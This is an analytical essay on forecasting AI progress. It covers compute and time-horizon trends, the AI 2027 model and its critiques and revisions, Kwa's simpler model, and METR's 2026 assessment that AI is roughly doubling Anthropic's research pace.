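Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. If investors wait to see the returns from one step before paying for the next, the delays add up, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster that the trend puts in 2030 would arrive around 2035. However, some companies build much faster, such as xAI, which finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. So far, growth in OpenAI's spending on compute has also increased, from about 2.2-fold a year at the time of the estimate to threefold now.

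Training runs have become longer, which helped increase training compute, but recent reports suggest they have levelled off at about two months. A company that trains for too long risks losing to a rival that starts later with better chips and methods. Most future growth in training compute therefore has to come from using more chips or better ones.

### The horizon has grown faster than compute

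OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, doubling every six months. By the rule above, the horizon should have doubled every six months too, but it has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. Research compute would have had to grow tenfold a year to explain that. OpenAI's total includes chips that serve customers, so its research compute may have grown at a different rate, but a gap that large is unlikely.

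Models reached a one-week horizon in November 2026. The seven-month trend would have reached it in about 2028, and the slowdown would have pushed this back to about 2030. The early arrival shows that something besides the growth of total compute has been lengthening the horizon. It also counts against the version of the model with falling γ, in which growth should have been slowing. It does not test what happens when compute slows, since the slowdown has not begun.

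### Whether research depends on experiments

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that only experiments improve algorithms, so having more or better researchers makes no difference. They call this central assumption contestable. It rules out a feedback loop in which AI quickly improves its own software without more chips, so the model would no longer apply if such a loop began.

Companies' spending suggests that experiments matter a lot. Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, and in one calculation they assume that training takes only a tenth of research compute. A company would be unlikely to buy so many chips for experiments if its only constraint were a shortage of good researchers.

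Epoch AI adds that the most useful inventions have been general methods for using more compute, and that training models to reason succeeded only once the underlying models were large enough. The MIT finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale supports this view.

Ho and Whitfill estimated in 2025 that labour influences algorithmic progress at OpenAI about twice as much as experiments do. Whitfill and colleagues put this into their model and found that halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But they assumed research staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. With the same numbers, a company could fully offset the halving if its research labour grew about fivefold a year. No company could hire that fast for long. AI agents might supply the labour, but they need chips too.

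The calculation also assumes that labour can always substitute for experiments. If testing an idea takes a large training run, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips. The main question is therefore how much progress researchers can make with small experiments, and nobody has settled it with a direct test.

A LessWrong analysis, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, takes a middle position. It adapts the AI Futures Model, which includes AI researchers, to estimate how much progress would slow if a company permanently lost 90% of its research compute. The estimate is about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

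In simplified form,

slowdown = (r × 10^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

Here r is the factor by which research effort falls, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research effort falls 3.6-fold and β is 1, the slowdown is the square root of 10 × 3.6, or 6. The slowdown is greater than 3.6 because the company also has only a tenth as much compute for training models that use its improvements, but it is less than 10 because the company has more time to improve its software before reaching each level of ability.

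This supports the view that AI researchers would still depend heavily on compute. However, the estimate of how much research effort depends on experiments comes from polling AI researchers, and the interval is wide mostly because the current rate of software progress is uncertain.

### Reinforcement learning and computation during use

Reinforcement learning could explain why the horizon has outpaced compute. For example, a company might use 4% of its training compute for reinforcement learning while its total training compute grows fourfold a year. If it raises the share to 20% the next year and nearly 100% the year after, its compute for reinforcement learning grows about 20-fold in each of those years. After that, it can grow only fourfold a year, in line with total training compute.

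If reinforcement learning is driving the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, the recent doubling time partly reflects a temporary gain from shifting compute to reinforcement learning. In that case, a chip shortage would have its full effect once that gain ends.

Reinforcement learning also means developers need less human writing and more compute. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on human-made problems totaling tens of millions of tokens (word fragments), and the model generated trillions of tokens while attempting them. *AI in 2030* expected developers to use up public human-written text before 2030, perhaps before 2027, but said that data generated this way could allow training to keep growing.

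Developers can also let a model compute for longer while it works. Epoch AI estimates that about ten times as much computation during use can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. A company that uses 1 unit of computing power for training and 100 for running its models could get equally good results with 10 units for each, so companies have good reason to keep the two fairly balanced. Longer computation could help if power at one site limits training, but it would help less in a general chip shortage because both uses need chips.

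Forecasts based on raw computing power may still overstate the slowdown for agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run agents, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold. If the horizon grew as fast as this capacity, it would double about every five and a half months.

But customers want the same computing capacity, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply. An agent that uses a lot of computation per task could therefore reach a month-long horizon in tests well before there were enough chips for it to take over many remote jobs.

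### Later dates from a longer starting horizon

The faster progress of 2026 shortens the delays because less growth is still needed. The dates below start from a 50% horizon of 40 hours at the end of November 2026 and assume, as before, that the 80% horizon is a fifth as long. In the rows with a slowdown, compute and the horizon both grow at a third of their earlier rates from January 2028.

| Doubling time until 2028 | Slowdown in 2028? | One month at 50% | One month at 80% |
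|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | No | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| 3.6 months | Yes | July 2027 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | No | February 2028 | June 2029 |
| 7 months | Yes | May 2028 | June 2032 |

A slowdown in 2028 now has little effect on the 50% milestone, so the paper's date of 2033 looks much too late. The slowdown delays the 80% reliability milestone by about six months if the recent pace lasts until 2028, but by three years if growth first falls back to the old seven-month rate. An employer would usually need more than 80% reliability, so compute could still greatly affect when agents can do whole remote jobs.

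## Modelling the automation of coding: AI 2027 and its revisions

Whitfill and colleagues left AI researchers out of their main model, but *AI 2027* centres on them. It is a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, where Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast AI progress. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company in March 2027, research speeds up, and AI soon becomes better than people at nearly everything.

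The authors set the story in 2027 because they thought it the most likely year, although their median forecasts were later. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

### The superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the calculations behind the date. Its milestone is a "superhuman coder", a system that would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best research engineer. The company could run 30 copies for each of its research engineers with 5% of its computing power. The system has to write and run experiments but need not choose which ones are worth running. The forecast assumes no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no major disruption to supply chains.

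Their first method extends METR's trend in 80% time horizons. It starts in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 working months. Lifland put it at ten working years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He thought a horizon of six months would be enough on real projects, measured by how long the best engineers take, but he chose a much longer one on METR's scale because its tasks are tidier than real projects and its times come from people new to the code.

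The forecasters were also unsure about the shape of the trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, and a 10% chance that it would slow down. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months,

time for n doublings = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they take 73 months. If each is 10% shorter than the last, they take 37 months. The same arithmetic for both requirements gives these dates:

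| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 working years (Lifland) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have their best models before the public does. Finally, they accounted for AI speeding up its own development. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic estimated 5.5 times. They had the speedup rise gradually to these levels from about 1.1 in 2025. With this feedback included, both got a median of 2027.

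### From a benchmark to an engineer's job

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks with automatic scores. A curve fitted to past scores put AI level with the best people on these tasks in 2026, and the forecasters adjusted this date by judgement. They then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

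| What the system still has to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete month-long coding projects 80% of the time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in very large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learn the kind of work AI companies do | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Become fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
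| Close any gap the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The last column comes from professional forecasters at FutureSearch. Their estimates add up to about 75 months, compared with 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic. After allowing for AI's help with research, the medians were 2032 for FutureSearch, 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

The largest disagreement was over work without tests or detailed instructions. Lifland expected that an AI able to complete huge coding projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. The FutureSearch forecasters pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores roughly ten times as often as human experts did, so they would lose more without a score to check. METR's results from November 2026 support the FutureSearch view, since models still did much worse on tasks that no program could score.

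### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model and its code, mainly criticising the superexponential curve. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

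titotal thought the authors had too little evidence to give this curve so much weight. Many curves fit METR's data about equally well. Two that titotal drew were almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other had reached only a few months.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that many curves fit, but defends superexponential growth with two other arguments. First, an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If AI can get there with a finite amount of effective compute, its horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Second, long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes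 planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, which an AI that can do 1,000-year tasks must already do well.

These arguments make it likely that the curve eventually bends upwards, but they give little indication of when. Lifland's intuition was that the bend would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. He also estimated how hard different doublings were, without checking what this implied for the model. Each doubling between hours and weeks came out about 7% easier than the last, and each between weeks and years about 30% easier. His estimates therefore suggest that the original curve accelerated too early.

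The authors also answered the nanosecond example. They tie the doubling time to the AI's ability, so a model that started from a much lower horizon should also start with a longer doubling time. That is reasonable, but the date still depends on two numbers that a few years of data cannot determine precisely. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the horizon would become infinite in September 2032, almost four years later.

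titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI had made research slower before 2025 than it would have been with no AI at all. The cause was a bug. The speedup was supposed to rise from 1.1 to 8.5 in such a way that the part above 1 grew by a constant percentage. Halfway to a superhuman coder it should have been

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The code applied the percentage growth to the whole speedup, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Fixing this alone moved the median nine months later. This fix, changes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and some smaller changes together moved Lifland's median for the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid both critics $500.

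They also admitted that a widely shared graph of the scenario's time horizons showed a simplified curve instead of the model's output, and this curve had its own bug.

titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on a model with such weak support. The authors answered that people cannot avoid making some assumption. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school is betting on what AI will be able to do by the time they graduate, even if they never put a number on it. This is a good defence of building models. But corrections that move a median by 27 months also show how little the original month was worth.

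The results so far do not show which curve was better. Twenty months after March 2025, constant doubling gives an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours, while doubling times that shorten give 12 hours. METR's result of about a working week at 50% reliability implies roughly 8 hours at 80%, if the 80% horizon is still a fifth as long. By December 2028, however, constant doubling gives a horizon of about six working weeks, while shortening doubling times give an infinite one.

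### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced its model with the one described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The new model's first milestone, the Automated Coder, is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is easier than the old one because the AI does not have to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

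In its first stage, the model extends METR's trend to the horizon that an Automated Coder is thought to need, and estimates the effective compute required to reach it. As effective compute approaches this level, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve to 100%. Tasks that AI cannot yet do delay the whole program, because it needs all its parts. Extra coders also interfere with each other's work, so 100 times as much coding labour speeds up the work only about tenfold.

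The model combines this labour with computing power to find how quickly the company can run experiments. Then

research effort = experiment rate × research taste

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = research effort ÷ efficiency^β

Here β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Higher efficiency then leads to more automation, as in Davidson's model.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which has research taste as good as the best human's. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at learning from the results. The model assumes that a one-in-a-thousand researcher gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. AI replaces the people with the worst taste first, which hardly raises the company's average taste. The gains become large only once AI has better taste than most of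 the staff.

In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. The main question is whether better taste alone can keep research accelerating. Better taste leads to more capable AI with still better taste, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. With Lifland's median settings, the second effect is stronger, so each doubling of research speed from taste alone takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings get shorter instead. Even if they don't, research can keep accelerating because the company continues to add chips.

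Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the milestone closest to a drop-in remote worker, arrives during this last stage. The authors define it as AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. It does not need to do all of them at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI computing power. Lifland's median for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence was about two years and Kokotajlo's was about a year and a half, so both expected AI that could do remote jobs soon after AI that could do all the coding. Their dates for remote jobs depend on the model's step from research ability to general ability, which the authors call very rough.

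### Why the date moved three to five years

With Lifland's settings, the original model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model gave December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the larger of the two differences, which is about five years:

| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
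| Computing power and staff numbers grow more slowly | about 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | about 1 year |
| New estimates, mainly of the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |

The two-year delay has two causes. In the old model, an AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the growth of algorithmic efficiency. In the new model, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so part of the gain fades. The new model also gives smaller speedups at every point before full automation, partly because it doesn't have the bug that titotal pointed out in his critique.

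Most of the delay came from better modelling rather than disappointing progress in AI. Lifland's personal forecast moved less than the model's, from 2030 to mid-2032, because he had already added time to the old model's date to allow for undiscovered mistakes. But his 2030 date was for the superhuman coder and his 2032 date for the easier Automated Coder, so his view had shifted by somewhat more than two years.

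### Whether each doubling gets easier

The new model kept the superexponential curve, with each doubling of the horizon about 8% easier than the last in Lifland's median case. This setting affects the forecast more than any other. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, the model gives an Automated Coder in 2029 if growth is superexponential and in 2034 if it is exponential. The exponential date becomes 2030 if the model starts from the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study of time horizons, found that changing the superexponential setting alone could put the date anywhere from 2028 to 2049.

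The required horizon is nearly as hard to choose. Kokotajlo set it at three years, and Lifland at more than a century. Kwa thought both were far longer than needed to automate enough coding that experiments and research taste become the main limits. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, going from a three-year horizon to a 125-year one takes two more calendar years. On a superexponential curve it takes much less time, so the effect of the chosen horizon also depends on the shape of the curve.

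METR's data cannot easily settle the question. The recent speedup in time horizons could be the start of superexponential growth, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says 50% horizons are already well into it. In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards explaining the speedup by companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up at the same time and he had no theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth on those. He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to build and to time people on. Forecasters would then be unable to tell which curve AI was following just when the curves began to differ.

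### Three anchors instead of one

By April 2026 progress had been faster than the group expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Because of METR's revised tasks and newer models, they shortened their doubling times for METR's trend from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut his required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

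This did not solve the underlying problem, since nobody knew which time horizon an Automated Coder needs or whether any finite horizon is the right test. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue. Each forecaster now weights the results from all three methods.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means no speedup. The group gives it the most weight because an Automated Coder implies a fairly definite uplift. The group also expects the trend to stay close to exponential until AI is near that level, so the shape of the curve matters less. But uplift is much harder to measure than time horizons.

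The model fits an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The group put recent growth in the index at 15 points a year, which matches the tenfold yearly growth in Anthropic's revenue. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow and use a median of five- to sevenfold a year. They then have to guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder.

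Revenue is the least direct of the three anchors because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. The choice of company matters too, since OpenAI's revenue has grown only about 3.3-fold a year since early 2024.

All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He had guessed the settings before seeing the dates they produced. However, the anchors are less independent than they look. The same people chose the settings for all three, using the same projections of computing power, and all three trends reflect the same few years of improvements in models. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the uplift model before he chose his uplift settings.

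### Kokotajlo's uplift calculation

The simple version takes only three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of the speedup that AI adds, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's medians were

- a coding uplift of 2 in August 2026
- an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder
- a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1.

The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings. At five months each, the doublings take about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

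Subtracting 1 matters because an uplift of 1 is the level without AI. An increase from 1.1 to 1.2 raises total speed by only 9% but doubles AI's contribution. Subtracting 1 also makes the calculation sensitive to small errors when uplift is low, as the table below shows. Each row changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs and keeps the other two.

| Changed input | Months needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
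| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift required 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |

The uplift of 4 is the geometric mean from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of what METR found in a trial with developers. METR thinks its results were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The full AI Futures Model gives a requirement of 32, which Kokotajlo lowered because a company could still prefer AI for coding even if it used AI less efficiently than it uses people.

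The doubling time has the weakest support. In surveys at Anthropic, staff estimated uplift at 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at 4 with Mythos Preview about seven months later. The part above 1 therefore doubled every two months, or every 3.5 months after adjusting for Mythos Preview being unusually capable for its date. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 1.25 is the median answer from a group selected for heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the 4 is a geometric mean. Staff probably also overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant overestimate would affect the starting point more than the trend, but it may have grown as better models made staff more enthusiastic. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

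Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor. METR (2026) uses a standard formula from economics in which

research uplift = M^s

where M is the factor by which the output of code grows and s is the share of their time that researchers spend coding. If they spend half their time coding and produce eight times as much code, research uplift is √8, or about 2.8. At Kokotajlo's requirement of 20 it would be about 4.5. The formula assumes that AI does not help with anything except code, which METR calls pessimistic.

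### How the authors' dates changed

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the authors had delayed their forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that the articles contained substantial errors. The dates are easy to confuse, because the milestone changed and the models' results often differed from what the authors themselves believed. This table gives only the authors' own medians, after they had adjusted the models by judgement:

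| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | Jurkovic: 2028; FutureSearch: 2033 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | mid-2032 | none |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | Brendan Halstead: 60% by January 2030 |

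The April 2026 update gives the December medians as late 2029 and early 2032, a few months different from the earlier figures. Halstead's own version of the model gave 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

In August the authors also clarified that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some had already assumed this and others had not thought much about it, so the table's rows are not perfectly comparable. The group revised its dates again in November 2026.

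### How the scenario has fared

The authors also make forecasts by comparing the pace of real-world progress with the pace in *AI 2027*. A stretch that takes 20 months in the scenario would take about 27 months at 75% of its pace and about 33 at 60%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put real progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 the estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures the authors included and how they combined them. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

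Some of the scenario's descriptions were accurate. Its section on early 2026 was titled "Coding Automation", which fits the rapid spread of coding agents that winter. It also put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the authors measured a gap of about seven months. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one in mid-2026, but there was no sign of this by August. The largest numerical error was in a survey measure of public attention to AI, which had not risen at all. That error is weak evidence about how fast the technology is improving.

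The error in uplift is more important. AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, before METR's first trial with developers was published. The AI Futures Project later judged that uplift in late 2025 was about what AI 2027 had estimated for the start of the year.

This matters because AI's help with research makes the scenario accelerate. In 2025 and early 2026, most of the scenario's progress still comes from people and chips, so the real world could keep up fairly well even with little uplift. If uplift stays behind, the real world should fall further behind as the scenario speeds up, and 75% of the scenario's pace would be too optimistic for 2027. However, the estimated pace rose between February and August.

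### Kwa's model with eight parameters

Kwa responded to the complexity of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, by building one with eight. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, he dropped time horizons and the separate treatment of research taste. His model has two equations. The first gives the growth of algorithmic efficiency, S:

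growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power each contribute. The second equation gives f, which follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v(log(C × S) − log E)))

C × S is effective compute, E is the amount at which AI can do half the research tasks, and v is how quickly automation increases with further gains in effective compute.

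As in the earlier example with Davidson's model, the tasks AI does never cause delays and people move to the remaining tasks, so the same amount of human labour gets 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as much done.

| Share automated (f) | Speedup of labour | Increase in research output with the same computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.5 |

The last column uses α = 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range. Its gains in output are much smaller because Kwa treats computing power as the more important input. Growth in computing power therefore matters a lot in his model, even when AI does almost all the work.

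Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that lead to later dates: capability does not grow superexponentially, AI approaches full automation of research but never reaches it, and more work on one task can't make up for less on another. He also lets additional computing power make up for scarce labour more easily than the AI Futures Model does, which leads to earlier dates.

He drew the settings at random from ranges based on other models and on conversations with researchers. He assumed that AI could do 25–50% of research tasks in January 2026, that algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032.

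A rough calculation shows where this date comes from. With v in the middle of its range, going from 37.5% automation to 99% requires about two million times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), that increase takes 5.7 years, from January 2026 to about September 2031. The full model gives a somewhat later date because ideas get harder to find and growth in computing power slows, which AI's help with research only partly offsets.

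The settings v and β matter most. The same rough calculation gives a date around the start of 2029 at the fast end of Kwa's range for v, and mid-2034 at the slow end. A high β of 0.9 moves the model's median only to 2034. The model would give a date after 2036 only with both slow automation and a high β. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress is deliberately slowed or hits a wall. He used "a wall" to mean that computing power and staff stop growing quickly around 2030, nobody finds a better design, and companies run out of useful new ways to spend their resources.

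Kwa's 2032 and Kokotajlo's mid-2028 are closer than they look, because Kokotajlo's date is for automating coding alone, while Kwa's is for automating 99% of all AI research work, including deciding what to try. Kwa's result is also useful because it does not depend on the superexponential curve, which could move the AI Futures Model's date by two decades.

The model is simple, but its inputs may be poor. Kwa built it in about 15 hours, called its settings educated guesses, and could not test it on earlier years because AI did so little of the research before 2025. He started from the assumption that AI could do 25–50% of research tasks in January 2026, which is equivalent to a speedup factor of 1.33 to 2. He suggested replacing that guess with measurements from controlled trials, records of how people use coding agents, and AI company employees' estimates of how much faster they now work.

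## Forecasting from the measured speedup of AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, provided the kind of measurements Kwa wanted, from inside one company. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was causing most of the acceleration.

A forecaster who trusts this result can assume that AI has already started to speed up its own development, and only has to estimate how quickly the effect will grow. Within a week, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates.

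### What METR measured

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

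Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). But METR saw those models' benchmark scores and knew when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. METR put the later pace at 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

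That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Critics of the original index had warned that modelling assumptions set the size of each step on the scale. If the steps near the top are too small, steady progress will look like acceleration.

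METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also drew on other evidence. Most of the team agreed with it, but METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far it applies to messier work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. That figure is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research, so if progress runs at twice the old pace, AI adds 0.8 of the old pace and everything else adds 0.2.

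AI was still mostly helping people do research. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

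### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

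Outsiders can use Anthropic's public models to roughly check the rise in the index, but they can't check why METR ruled out training compute or how it arrived at 80%. Forecasters need these two judgements, because without them the result shows only that one company is progressing faster, and the cause could be anything from hiring to better data. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

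METR's assessment is still more credible than a company's claim about itself. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. It was also willing to contradict the company. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version of the same document implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

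### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speedup of researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she estimated that if AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. She reached this estimate in three steps.

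She began by separating training compute from algorithmic efficiency. Researchers improve only the efficiency, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to supply all the extra progress:

required speedup of efficiency gains = 2 + (old growth of compute ÷ old growth of efficiency)

Both growth rates are measured in orders of magnitude per year. If efficiency and compute used to contribute equally, efficiency must now grow three times as fast as before. If efficiency used to grow twice as fast as compute, it must now grow 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it. This step assumes that compute growth has not changed, and that capability scores rise by the same amount for each order of magnitude of effective compute.

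Cotra then converted the speedup in efficiency gains into a speedup in labour. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally in the standard economic formula that METR had used for research uplift. Research speed then rises with the square root of labour, so speeding up research 2 to 3 times requires speeding up labour 4 to 9 times.

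The result depends heavily on that assumption, as the table shows for three estimates of how much labour matters:

| Exponent on labour | Labour speedup needed for 2x efficiency gains | For 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (near the middle of Kwa's range) | 32 | 243 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.67 (labour matters twice as much as experiments) | 2.8 | 5.2 |

The first row is hard to believe. In Kwa's model, a 32-fold speedup means AI does about 97% of the research work, which does not fit METR's description of AI mainly assisting people. If METR is right about the cause, either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or AI is also helping researchers choose better experiments.

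Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring and growth in computing power used to offset this and kept progress steady. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate. AI therefore has to provide an ever larger speedup to maintain the new pace.

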